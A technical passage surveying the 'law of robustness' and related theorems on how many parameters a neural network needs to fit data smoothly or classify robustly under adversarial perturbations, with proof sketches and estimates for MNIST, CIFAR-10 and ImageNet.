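For ordinary networks, the bound depends on the size of the weights only through a logarithm, but this logarithm grows with the number of layers $D$, so the bound becomes $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$. For a fixed number of parameters, this lower bound is weaker for deeper networks, which would fit Gowal and colleagues' finding that deeper networks were more robust than wider ones of equal size. It doesn't show that deep networks can be smoother, though, and Bubeck and Sellke know of no network that takes advantage of the difference. They also recover the bound without $D$ for networks where the product of the layers' largest stretching factors is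 at most polynomial in size.

The second assumption is isoperimetry. In symbols, every function with Lipschitz constant $L$ must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\ \le\ 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

where $\mathbb{E}f$ is the average of $f$ and $c$ is a constant of the distribution. For a Gaussian distribution scaled so that a typical input has length 1, $c$ equals 1. If $d$ is 3,072 and $L$ is 1, the chance that $f$ differs from its average by 0.1 or more is less than one in two million.

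Photographs hardly form a single cloud like this, because cats and lorries differ systematically. The theorem therefore allows a mixture of several isoperimetric distributions, as long as there are few of them compared with $n$. It also holds for data on some curved surfaces inside the space of all images, where $d$ is the dimension of the surface. This is the main reason for using an effective dimension in the formula instead of the number of pixels.

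The third assumption is that the noise level is above zero. If a simple smooth rule gives every label, a model with few parameters can represent the rule and fit the data perfectly. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited data sets is inaccurate or mislabelled. If these errors were random flips between two classes, the noise level would be 0.13. A network does not have to fit the errors, however. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the theorem's conclusion does not apply if training stops when the training error reaches the noise level, and they cite experiments in which early stopping improved adversarial training.

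### Why a small class of smooth functions cannot fit noise

Most of the proof appears in a simplified case, where the labels are coin flips and we choose one function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ before seeing the data. To reproduce the labels, $f$ has to equal 1 on about half of the training inputs and −1 on the rest. But $f$ is nearly constant on most inputs, so it takes at least one of these two values with probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$ on each input. About half of the examples need that value, so the chance that $f$ fits all of them is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, up to constants in the exponent.

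A model class contains many functions, and one of them could fit by luck. The chance that at least one of $N$ functions fits is no more than $N$ times the chance for a single function. This product stays tiny unless $\log N$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. If each of the $p$ weights could take ten values, there would be $10^p$ functions and $\log N$ would be $2.3p$. So $p$ must be at least of order $nd/L^2$, which is the law for this simplified case.

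The full proof has to deal with labels that are only partly random and with a fit that is only approximate. Write $g(x)$ for the expected label at input $x$ and $z_i=y_i-g(x_i)$ for the noise in the $i$-th label. Expanding the square gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2=\frac1n\sum_i z_i^2+\frac2n\sum_i z_i\,g(x_i)-\frac2n\sum_i z_i f(x_i)+\frac1n\sum_i\big(g(x_i)-f(x_i)\big)^2$$

On the right, the first term is close to $\sigma^2$, and the second is close to zero because the noise is unrelated to $g$. The last term cannot be negative. The total can therefore fall to $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$ only if the average of $z_i f(x_i)$ is at least about $\varepsilon/2$. Bubeck and Sellke use $\varepsilon/4$ to leave room for chance variation. A function that fits below the noise level must therefore correlate with the noise in this training set.

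Such a correlation is very unlikely for a single smooth function picked in advance. By isoperimetry, $f(x_i)$ rarely strays from its average by much more than $L/\sqrt d$. The constant part of $f$ contributes almost nothing, since the noise averages nearly zero over the training set. The rest is an average of $n$ small random terms, typically about $\sigma L/\sqrt{nd}$ in size. The chance that it reaches a multiple of $\varepsilon$ is at most about $\exp(-\varepsilon^2nd/(C\sigma^2L^2))$ for some constant $C$.

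Real weights vary continuously, so the number of functions is infinite. Bubeck and Sellke lay a grid over the possible weights, fine enough that every smooth function in the class differs from one on the grid by at most $\varepsilon/8$. This takes at most $(1+60WJ/\varepsilon)^p$ grid points. Here $W$ is the diameter of the region of allowed weights and $J$ is the fastest rate at which the output can change with the weights. Adding up the chances over the grid leaves almost no hope of a fit unless

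$$p\,\log\!\left(1+\frac{60WJ}{\varepsilon}\right)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\varepsilon^2\,nd}{\sigma^2L^2}$$

and solving this for $L$ gives the theorem. The parameter count appears only because it measures how many distinguishable functions the class contains.

### A sum of bumps shows that nd is enough

The requirement cannot be raised much beyond $nd$, because a simple function meets it. Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump on each training point:

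$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\;b\big(\lVert x-x_i\rVert\big)$$

where $b$ is 1 at distance zero and falls to 0 by distance 1. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always more than 1 apart, so every other bump has vanished at $x_i$ and $f(x_i)$ equals $y_i$ exactly. If we narrow the bumps to a radius of 1/2, they don't overlap at all and the whole function is as smooth as a single bump. Describing it takes $d$ coordinates and one label per training point, which makes $n(d+1)$ parameters. For a data set with the dimensions of CIFAR-10, that is 154 million.

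The same construction works with fewer parameters, but the resulting function is less smooth. The inputs are first projected onto a fixed subspace with $p/n$ dimensions, and the bumps are placed there. Projection multiplies the distances between points by about $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$, so the bumps have to be narrower by the same factor and steeper by its inverse. Keeping 30 dimensions out of 3,072 would cut the count to about 1.5 million parameters and make the function about ten times steeper. Up to logarithmic factors, this steepness matches the lower bound for nearly all $p$ between $n$ and $nd$.

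The bumps also show that the theorem's conditions are weak, because a function can meet them just by storing the training set. This function outputs 0 away from the training points, so it would be useless for classifying a new photograph.

### The estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compare their prediction with the MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, but call the comparison highly speculative. The robust accuracy of those networks jumped near $2\times10^5$ parameters, then rose to about 95% at around $3\times10^6$. MNIST has 60,000 images, so an effective dimension between 15 and 150 puts $nd$ between roughly $10^6$ and $10^7$. That range overlaps the one over which robust accuracy rose. The classical rule of one parameter per equation would suggest a number of order $10^4$, which is much further off.

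ImageNet has 14 million images of about 200,000 values each, and Bubeck and Sellke guess that the effective dimension is about a hundredth of that. Under the law, smooth fitting would then need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters. At the time, robustly trained ImageNet networks had between $10^8$ and $10^9$. Bubeck and Sellke raise the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not yet exist simply because the networks were a hundred times too small.

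Both estimates depend heavily on the effective dimension, as the products below show.

| Data set | Effective dimension | Origin of that number | $nd$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | rounded from published estimates | $6\times10^5$ |
| MNIST | 15 to 150 | range used by Bubeck and Sellke | $9\times10^5$ to $9\times10^6$ |
| MNIST | 784 | number of pixels | $5\times10^7$ |
| ImageNet | 40 | published estimate | $6\times10^8$ |
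| ImageNet | 2,000 | a hundredth of the raw size | $3\times10^{10}$ |
| ImageNet | 200,000 | raw size | $3\times10^{12}$ |

Bubeck and Sellke mention the published estimate of 40 for ImageNet's dimension. If they had used it, the law would have given no reason to expect that existing networks have too few parameters. They argue that the value could be higher because a sphere of radius $r$ behaves as if its dimension were $d/r^2$, so data confined to a small region can act as if they had more dimensions than they do. But nobody has measured this radius for photographs.

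The noise level is just as uncertain. Bubeck and Sellke suggest using the error rate of a good non-robust model, which is a couple of per cent for MNIST, but their estimate then leaves out the factor $\varepsilon/\sigma$. If 2% of two-class labels flip at random, the noise level is 0.08, and even a perfect fit needs only 0.08 times $nd$ parameters. That lowers the MNIST prediction to between 70,000 and 700,000 parameters, which also overlaps with the observed range. Because the dimension and the noise level each make the prediction uncertain by a factor of ten, and the constants are unknown, agreement with the MNIST experiment is weak support for the law.

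The theorem and the experiments being compared also differ in what they measure and assume. The theorem relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, but Mądry and colleagues measured robust accuracy on test images. Their attacker could change each pixel only by a limited amount, while the theorem uses Euclidean distance. The theorem also assumes squared error and a single output, and their networks had ten outputs and a different loss. Later theorems remove some of these differences.

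### Other losses and decision boundaries

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which penalises a low predicted probability for the correct class. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, extend the law to this loss and to models with several outputs. Bubeck and Sellke had already sketched an extension to other losses, but only for a single output. Das and colleagues work with Bregman divergences, which come from a convex function $\phi$:

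$$D_\phi(y,\hat y)=\phi(y)-\phi(\hat y)-\langle\nabla\phi(\hat y),\,y-\hat y\rangle$$

This is the height of $\phi$ at the label $y$ above its tangent plane at the prediction $\hat y$. Taking $\phi(y)=\lVert y\rVert^2$ gives squared error, and taking $\phi(y)=\sum_k y_k\log y_k$ gives cross-entropy. For all these losses, the best possible prediction is the expected label, so the noise level depends only on the data, as the proof requires.

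The extension becomes weaker as the number of outputs $K$ grows, because its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant shrinks in proportion to $1/K$. The required number of parameters therefore shrinks by a factor of $K^2$, which is 100 for ten classes and a million for the thousand classes common in ImageNet experiments. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) improved the $1/K$ factor to $1/\sqrt K$ for squared error, and removed it for noise that doesn't depend on the input. So having many classes need not weaken the law much for squared error, but the $1/K$ factor remains for cross-entropy.

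The Lipschitz constant can be a poor measure of a classifier's robustness. Halving all of a network's output scores halves its Lipschitz constant without changing any decisions. The constant also depends on the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small, so no similar law holds for the average slope.

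Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, use a measure that avoids both problems, namely the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. They consider a finite set of classifiers and let $p$ be the logarithm of their number, in keeping with the role that $p$ plays in the original proof. Suppose that even the best classifier in the set misclassifies a share of at least $\varepsilon$ of new examples, and that some classifier has a training error at least $\varepsilon$ below this minimum. If $p$ is at least $n$ and the decision regions meet some mild conditions, the average distance for that classifier is at most of order

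$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}$$

When $p$ is close to $n$ and inputs have typical length 1, this distance is of order $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.02 for 3,072 dimensions. The distance can stay constant as $d$ grows only when $p$ approaches $nd$.

This version also relaxes the assumption about noise. Bubeck and Sellke require some randomness in the labels themselves, while this version requires only that no classifier in the set is accurate on all new data, whatever the reason. For networks with continuous weights, however, von Berg and colleagues have to use the Lipschitz constant again. They bound the ratio of the average winning margin to the Lipschitz constant, so one steep place can again make the ratio small.

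They also tested how the distance changes with width. They trained fully connected networks with widths from 128 to 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks with widths up to 1,024 on CIFAR-10, to at least 99% training accuracy. For each input, they increased the size of an attack until the network's prediction changed. The average distance grew with width and then levelled off. It grew in the same way for MNIST networks with step-shaped activations, which have no finite Lipschitz constant.

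The growth in distance agrees with the law, but the levelling off doesn't obviously follow from it. The largest fully connected network on CIFAR-10, with eight hidden layers of 2,048 units, has about 36 million weights, less than a quarter of $nd$ with $d$ set to the number of colour values. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that the distance stops growing when a network comes close to the best classifier its class allows, since more stability would then reduce accuracy. A low effective dimension could also explain the levelling off. The experiment also varies width and parameter count together, and the fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it provides little evidence about networks that classify well.

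### Data without isoperimetry

The factor $d$ comes entirely from isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang drop this assumption and require only that the inputs lie within a ball of radius 1, which is true of images after rescaling. Their bound is of order

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{p}}$$

and it holds for any norm, including the ℓ∞ norm that image attacks use. Under this bound, about $n$ parameters might be enough for a smooth fit. Wu, Huang and Zhang consider this consistent with practice, since they describe networks with a million parameters as fitting CIFAR-10 robustly.

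The weaker lower bound covers more distributions, but the stronger bound still holds for isoperimetric ones, so the weaker bound doesn't show that $n$ parameters suffice. As evidence that their bound is tight, Wu, Huang and Zhang cite earlier work by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj on two-layer networks, where the smallest possible Lipschitz constant is about $\sqrt{n/m}$. But $m$ is the number of hidden units, not parameters. Each unit has $d$ weights, so $p$ is about $md$ and the expression becomes $\sqrt{nd/p}$, which again includes the factor $d$.

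The choice of norm can matter, as a made-up example shows. Take 50,000 images whose 3,072 values are all independent and uniform between 0 and 1, with random labels. Two images differ by less than 0.2 in a given value with probability 0.36, and the chance that any pair is this close on all of the first 26 values is below 1%. We can therefore centre a box-shaped bump on each training image, using only these 26 values, and have it reach zero when any of them has changed by 0.1. The bumps don't overlap, and an attacker who changes every value by up to 8/255 can lower the output at a training image by less than a third. This function memorises all the labels robustly with 1.35 million parameters, under 1% of $nd$.

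The function is consistent with the Euclidean law because large changes to a few of the 26 values can flip its output, which makes it steep in Euclidean terms. A per-pixel limit rules out such changes. Bubeck and Sellke believe that some variant of their law holds for the ℓ∞ norm, and their proof works for any norm in which isoperimetry holds. But the example means that a variant for per-pixel limits can't always keep the full factor $d$. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so the example doesn't settle how many parameters real images need.

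Wu, Huang and Zhang prove that any fit below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of order at least $\varepsilon n^{1/d}$, however many parameters it uses. As more points are packed into a ball, some of them must be closer together, and a function that fits different labels at nearby points must be steep. For 50,000 images in 3,072 dimensions, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004, so the bound has no practical effect. If the effective dimension is 10, $n^{1/d}$ is about 3. A low dimension therefore reduces the number of parameters required by Bubeck and Sellke's law, but it also makes a very smooth fit impossible at any size.

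Peter weakens the isoperimetry assumption without dropping it. He assumes only that the probability of a large deviation falls exponentially with its size, which is slower than the Gaussian rate. This covers all suitably scaled log-concave distributions (those whose density has a concave logarithm), with an extra factor of $\log d$ in the distribution's constant. The rate $\sqrt{nd/p}$ still holds, but only when $p$ times a logarithm is at most $61n$. In high dimensions, that limit is far below $nd$, so the result shows that networks with at most a few dozen parameters per example cannot fit such data smoothly, but not that smooth fitting requires about $nd$ parameters. Peter proves that some limit of this kind is unavoidable. He also extends the law to dependent examples, such as successive states of a Markov chain.

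Whether photographs satisfy any of these conditions is an open question. Von Berg and colleagues tested the idea on artificial Gaussian data, where they could control how tightly the inputs concentrate. When they weakened the concentration by increasing the variance, stability grew less with width.

### Networks with arbitrary weights

The three-layer counterexample left open whether two-layer networks obey the law when their weights can be of any size. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured that they do. In July 2026, Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved this, up to a logarithm, for networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A ReLU network with $m$ hidden units that fits below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of order at least

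$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{m\log(mnd/\varepsilon)}}$$

when the inputs are Gaussian or uniform on a sphere.

Shmalo puts a grid over the functions rather than the weights, because unlimited weights would need an infinite grid. Each hidden unit makes the function bend along one flat surface in the input space. Two units can have enormous weights that nearly cancel only if they bend along the same surface, and then one can merge them into a single unit. After merging, only one unit bends at a point that lies on a single surface, and it changes the slope there by its coefficient. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ lies between $-L$ and $L$, so the coefficient is at most $2L$ (with a small correction on the sphere), however large the original weights were.

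Shmalo can then replace the number of hidden units with the number of distinct surfaces along which the function bends. Thousands of redundant units that bend the function along the same surface count as one. The number of surfaces therefore reflects what the network computes better than the number of weights does.

Shmalo also gives a two-layer ReLU network with $2n$ hidden units that fits any labels exactly with a Lipschitz constant below 5, if the training inputs point in sufficiently different directions. The sum of bumps was not a network of this type, so this example shows that the law is nearly tight for two-layer networks too, at least at that width. The case of smooth activations is still open except for very narrow networks, because two smooth units with huge weights can cancel almost perfectly without sharing a surface.

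The restriction on weights was the least troubling assumption for practical networks. Trained networks don't have weights with hundreds of digits, and the bound depends only logarithmically on the size of the weights.

### How large the constants are

The tilde in $\tilde\Omega$ hides constants and logarithms, and these decide whether the theorem has anything to say about a given network. Peter works them out. For independent data and a single output, he proves that

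$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon}{512}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{c\,Q}},\qquad Q=p\log\!\left(\frac{48WJ}{\varepsilon}\right)+\log\frac{16}{\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the statement fails. The proof also needs $n\varepsilon^2$ to be at least $4096\log(16/\delta)$.

For 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, as in CIFAR-10, and $\delta$ = 1%, the condition on $n$ requires $\varepsilon$ to be at least 0.78. Since $\varepsilon$ can't exceed the noise level, the theorem can apply to two-class labels only if at least 26% of them are randomly flipped.

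If the labels are coin flips, $\varepsilon$ can be 1. With the most favourable values for the other quantities, $c=1$ and $W=J=1$, the bound forces the Lipschitz constant above 1 only if the model has fewer than 150 parameters, whereas $nd$ is 154 million. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, and the true threshold may be far higher. But nobody has proved that a CIFAR-10 network with ten million parameters, or even ten thousand, is too small to fit its training data smoothly. The theorems establish how the requirement grows with $n$ and $d$, but treating $nd$ itself as the threshold means guessing that the constants are close to 1.

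### From smooth fitting to robust accuracy

The largest gap is between fitting the training data smoothly and classifying new images robustly. In their MNIST comparison, Bubeck and Sellke assume that a small robust test error implies a small training error and a small Lipschitz constant. They call the actual relationship between these three quantities "a fantastic open problem".

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take up this problem for squared error and an attacker who can move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to $\rho$. Such an attacker can change the output of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ by at most $L\rho$. If the ordinary training error is $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$, the robust training error is therefore at most $(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}+L\rho)^2$. The robust test error, on the other hand, is at least $\sigma^2$, because no function can predict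 the noise in new labels. The difference between the two satisfies

$$\text{robust test error}-\text{robust training error}\ \ge\ \sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}+L\rho\big)^2$$

In the example with 10% of the labels flipped, a perfect fit with $L=1$ and $\rho=0.1$ has a robust training error of at most 0.01 and a robust test error of at least 0.36. This guaranteed gap grows as the function gets smoother. A network with enough parameters to memorise noise smoothly is robust around its training examples, including the mislabelled ones, but memorising the noise does not help it on new examples.

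From this gap, More and colleagues derive lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. For the class of all smooth functions, the bound has the same order $n^{1/d}$ that Wu, Huang and Zhang found. For functions with a small robust loss, it also depends on $\rho$. Neither bound depends on the number of parameters $p$, which they note would appear only under a further assumption such as isoperimetry. Their work relates smoothness to robust test error but does not show how either depends on model size.

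The law of robustness therefore gives a minimum size for networks that memorise noise smoothly, which a robust classifier doesn't have to do. In the scaling-law experiments of Bartoldson and colleagues, the networks were mostly trained on each generated image only once, so they had little opportunity to memorise individual labels. They could have far fewer than $nd$ parameters without contradicting any of these theorems. Establishing a minimum size for robust classification itself would require a proof that doesn't assume the training error is below the noise level.

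## Other theorems on the size a robust classifier needs

Other theorems don't use the Lipschitz constant. They concern how large a network must be to correctly label every image the attacker can produce. A number of parameters proportional to $nd$ is enough when the attacker starts from the training images, but for new images the network's size must, in the worst cases, grow exponentially with the dimension. A network that is large enough can still be fragile after training.

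### Fitting every labelling robustly

The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the size of the largest set of points that the class can split into two groups in every possible way. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) uses it to compare ordinary and robust fitting of a training set. The training set has $n$ inputs more than $2\delta$ apart, and an attacker can move each one by a Euclidean distance of up to $\delta$. A class that can robustly fit every two-class labelling of every such training set has a VC dimension of at least about $nd/2$. For ordinary fitting, a four-layer network with about $n$ parameters is enough, and its VC dimension is at most of order $n\log n$.

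The proof places $n/2$ centres far apart and puts $d$ points around each, every one a tiny step from the centre along a different axis. However these points are labelled, a hyperplane near each centre separates the two labels. The surface of a ball of radius $\delta$ is almost flat at such a small scale, so one ball on each side of the hyperplane can contain all the points on that side. By assumption, some classifier in the class labels all $n$ of these separate balls correctly, so it also labels all $nd/2$ points correctly. The factor $d$ appears because each pair of balls contains $d$ points.

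The number of parameters this takes depends on depth. A ReLU network with $H$ layers and $p$ parameters has a VC dimension of at most order $Hp\log p$, so if the depth is fixed, $p$ must be at least about $nd$, up to a logarithmic factor. If the depth can grow with the network, the VC dimension can reach order $p^2$, and the requirement drops to about $\sqrt{nd}$. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves this weaker bound for both Euclidean and per-pixel attacks. For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million and $\sqrt{nd}$ is about 12,400.

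Unlike the universal law, these bounds assume neither isoperimetry nor label noise. But they require one class of networks to fit every labelling of a worst-case set of points, whereas a network trained on CIFAR-10 has to fit only one labelling.

### How the strength of the attack changes the requirement

*On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) shows that, without robustness, a network can memorise $n$ training examples with about $\sqrt n$ parameters. Ignoring logarithms, that is 224 parameters for 50,000 images, but each weight must then be stored to very high precision. Two-class labels for 50,000 images contain up to 50,000 bits, so storing them in ordinary 32-bit weights takes at least 1,563 weights.

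Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, construct a robust equivalent for an attacker who can change every input value by up to $\mu$. Let $\lambda$ be the separation of the training set: any two images with different labels differ by at least $\lambda$ in some value. The classes are numbered from 1, and each training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$ gets a function

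$$E_i(x)=y_i-\frac{y_i}{\lambda-2\mu}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max\big(|x_j-x_{ij}|-\mu,\;0\big)$$

where $j$ runs over the input values. Changes of up to $\mu$ leave every term of the sum at zero, so $E_i$ equals $y_i$ everywhere the attacker can move $x_i$. If the attacker starts from an image with a different label, at least one value still differs from $x_i$ by $\lambda-\mu$ or more. The sum is then at least $\lambda-2\mu$, and $E_i$ is zero or negative. The network outputs the largest of the $E_i$, which is always the right label.

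This works for every $\mu$ below $\lambda/2$. Beyond that, some training sets have no robust classifier, because the attacker can turn two images with different labels into the same image. The network has $(n-1)(12d+5)+2$ nonzero parameters. For CIFAR-10 that is 1.84 billion parameters in about 100,000 layers, so the construction is useful only for proving that order $nd$ parameters are enough.

Weaker attacks need less. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, express the requirement through a ratio $r$, the attack radius divided by half the smallest distance between two training inputs with different labels. At $r=1$ the regions around two such inputs touch. Let $s$ be the number of nonzero parameters that suffices for every training set of a given size and dimension. For Euclidean attacks with $r$ above $1/(5\sqrt d)$, or about 0.004 for CIFAR-10, they prove

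$$\min\!\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}},\,\sqrt d\right\}\sqrt n\;\lesssim\; s\;\lesssim\; nd\,r^2+d$$

up to constants and logarithms. The table evaluates both sides for 50,000 inputs in 3,072 dimensions, with the constants set to 1 and the logarithms left out.

| Ratio $r$ | Nonzero parameters necessary | Nonzero parameters sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 225 | 1.5 million |
| 0.3 | 234 | 14 million |
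| 0.5 | 258 | 38 million |
| 0.9 | 513 | 124 million |
| close to 1 | 12,400 | 154 million |

For extremely weak attacks, $\sqrt n+d$ parameters are enough, so robustness requires almost no extra parameters. Li and colleagues cite measurements on real data sets in which the attack radius is often much smaller than the distance between classes, so the upper rows are more relevant. But the two columns differ by factors of thousands, and the true requirement could be almost anywhere between them.

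### A worked case: why the first layer must be wide

The bounds become much tighter if parameters equal to zero are counted too. Kim and colleagues show that the upper and lower bounds then match up to logarithmic factors when the input dimension is comparable to the number of examples or larger. The lower bound then comes mainly from the width of the first layer.

In one dataset, the $d$ unit vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere have one label, and the origin has the other. The two classes are a distance of 1 apart, and the attacker can move each point by up to a fraction $r$ of half that distance, which is $r/2$. If the first layer has $m < d$ units, changes to the input in some directions have no effect on the layer's output. These directions form the null space of its weight matrix, which has dimension at least $d-m$.

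By moving both the origin and a unit vector, the attacker can make the difference between them equal to any vector within $r$ of that unit vector. If one of these differences lies in the null space, the first layer gives the same output for both points, so the network misclassifies one of them. The null space must therefore be at least $r$ away from each of the $d$ unit vectors. The squared distances from these vectors to the null space add up to at most $m$, so at least one is at most $m/d$, and therefore $m\ge r^2d$.

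In three dimensions, a single unit that computes $x_1+x_2-x_3$ has a null space 0.58 away from each standard basis vector, so it can't withstand a ratio above 0.58. A ratio of 0.9 requires three units. In 3,072 dimensions, the same ratio requires 2,489 units, which have 7.6 million incoming weights in total.

Nearly all of those weights can be zero, however. For the same data set, consider the network

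$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max\big(x_j-\tfrac12,\;0\big)$$

For any $r$ below 1, the network outputs zero on every perturbed version of the origin and a positive value on every perturbed unit vector. Its first layer has 3,072 hidden units, which meets the required width, but each unit has only one incoming weight, so the layer is 99.97% sparse.

The required width also depends on the attack. For per-pixel attacks, Yu and colleagues prove that some training sets need a width of at least $d$, but *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025) shows that a width proportional to $\log n$ can be enough. Kim and colleagues reconcile the two results by pointing out that the narrow networks work only for ratios up to $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.018 for CIFAR-10.

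### Why new data can need far larger networks

All these constructions only store the training set. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, gives examples of classification tasks where a simple rule is accurate on new data but only a complex rule is robust. Since no simple robust rule exists for these tasks, more data or a better training method would not make a simple classifier robust.

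In the first example the label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input value independently equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. A linear rule can predict the label from the sign of the sum of all the values. With 100,000 values, the sum averages 2,000 in the direction of the label and has a standard deviation of about 316, so the rule is almost never wrong. Random noise of up to 0.5 per value mostly cancels out. But an attacker who moves every value by 0.5 against the label shifts the sum by 50,000, which almost always flips its sign.

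A linear rule that uses fewer values is less vulnerable but less accurate. If it uses only one value, it is right 51% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.5 can't flip the sign. If it adds three values, its clean accuracy rises to 51.5%, but under attack it is right only when all three match the label, which happens 13% of the time. This trade-off disappears if the classifier first rounds every value to −1 or 1. As on MNIST, rounding takes few extra parameters, and here it undoes the attack completely.

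Nakkiran's second example requires a much larger robust classifier. The input contains a string $z$ of random bits and one extra number. The label is $g(z)$, where $g$ is a function without any pattern, such as one whose value on each possible string is chosen by a separate coin flip. The extra number is $\varepsilon$ if the label is 1 and 0 if the label is 0, so on clean inputs this number alone always gives the right label.

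An attacker who can change each value by $\varepsilon$ can make the extra number the same for both classes. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2, the bits remain readable, so a robust classifier exists, but it has to compute $g$ from them. For a typical $g$, that takes about as much storage as a complete table of answers, which has about a million entries for 20 bits and $10^{30}$ for 100 bits. Nakkiran considers such a function unlikely to occur in nature, but notes that the argument only requires $g$ to be too hard for networks of the size in use to compute.

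Li and colleagues obtain a similar result for linearly separable data. They lay a grid over all the dimensions except the last and put one point at each grid position. Each point's last coordinate is slightly above or below 1/2, depending on its label. A linear rule that reads this coordinate classifies every point correctly, but the attacker can set it to exactly 1/2. A robust classifier must then determine the label from the grid position, and these labels can be arbitrary.

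With five positions per dimension, the grid has about two million points in ten dimensions and more than $10^{2146}$ in 3,072 dimensions. Li and colleagues use the VC dimension to prove that for some labellings the network must be exponentially large in $d$, even if it is allowed to misclassify a tenth of the points under attack. In practice, more parameters alone wouldn't solve this problem, because a training set of 50,000 examples provides the labels of at most 50,000 grid positions, and the other labels can't be predicted.

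The effective dimension of photographs is much lower. For data on a $k$-dimensional surface, Li and colleagues prove that a size exponential in $k$, apart from logarithmic factors, is enough, and that some cases need it. Their upper bound covers only attacks that stay on the surface, which real attackers need not do. Their lower bound is of order

$$\Big(2\varepsilon\sqrt{d/k}\Big)^{-k/2}$$

where $2\varepsilon$ is the separation between the classes. For MNIST, with $k$ about 10 and the usual attack limit of 0.3, $\varepsilon$ has to be above 0.3. The expression in brackets is then more than 5, and the bound falls below one parameter.

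Li and colleagues conjecture that limited expressive power explains why robust accuracy is so much lower on test images than on training images. Their theorems show that this is possible, but photographs are evidently easier than the worst case. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network is robust on most CIFAR-10 test images with a few hundred million parameters, far fewer than a number exponential in the 3,072 input values of each image.

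### Enough parameters do not guarantee robustness

Training must also find the robust network, which can be hard even when the network is tiny. Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer of two units can fit a given training set robustly, which means that no known method solves every such problem in a reasonable time.

Whether a large model is robust depends on the kind of model. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) study two simplified models trained on clean examples until they fit all the labels. Sensitivity, their measure of fragility, is the slope of the output at a new input multiplied by the input's length. A robust model's sensitivity must not grow with the size of the problem.

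The first is a random-feature model, a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights while training changes only the output weights. With common activations such as tanh, its sensitivity grows at least as fast as $n^{1/6}$ however many features it has, so it can have far more than $nd$ parameters and still be fragile. The number of features cancels in the proof because one factor grows in proportion to it and another shrinks in the same proportion. The theorem assumes isoperimetric inputs, noisy labels and $n$ well below $d^{3/2}$.

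The second model replaces a two-layer network with its linear approximation around the starting weights. This approximation, known as the neural tangent kernel regime, is accurate when the weights move very little during training. Bombari and colleagues use an even activation, one with the same value at $x$ and $-x$, such as $x^2$. The sensitivity is then at most of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$, up to a logarithmic factor, so the model becomes robust once $p$ reaches about $nd$, which matches the universal law's lower bound. But the proof requires the number of hidden units to be at least about the number of examples and at most about the number of input dimensions, so it doesn't cover CIFAR-10, which has 16 times as many examples as input dimensions.

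In their experiments on artificial data, the second model's sensitivity kept falling as the model grew when the activation function was $x^2$, but with tanh it levelled off about ten times higher. The difference was still visible on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ greatly in robustness because of the activation function alone.

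Bombari and colleagues leave adversarial training to future work. Gao and colleagues prove that adversarial training brings a wide enough network close to the lowest robust training loss available near its starting weights. This guarantee covers only the attack used in training, and for deep networks it requires a width of at least order $d^2$, or about nine million units per layer for CIFAR-10. Their proof that a robust network exists near the starting weights can require a width exponential in $d$. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) is a later attempt to avoid this exponential dependence. These theorems help explain why very wide networks train well, but they don't show that training fails in small ones.

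### What a shrinking network should lose

These results suggest that a shrinking network should lose its robust fit to the training images before its ordinary fit, because memorising labels takes far fewer parameters when nobody attacks. They also suggest a gradual loss. If we set $s=ndr^2$ in the upper bound of Kim and colleagues, the attack ratio that $s$ weights are known to withstand is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{s}{nd}}$$

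Removing 99% of the weights thus cuts the guaranteed ratio to a tenth. A better-designed network might keep more of that ratio, since the formula comes from a particular construction.

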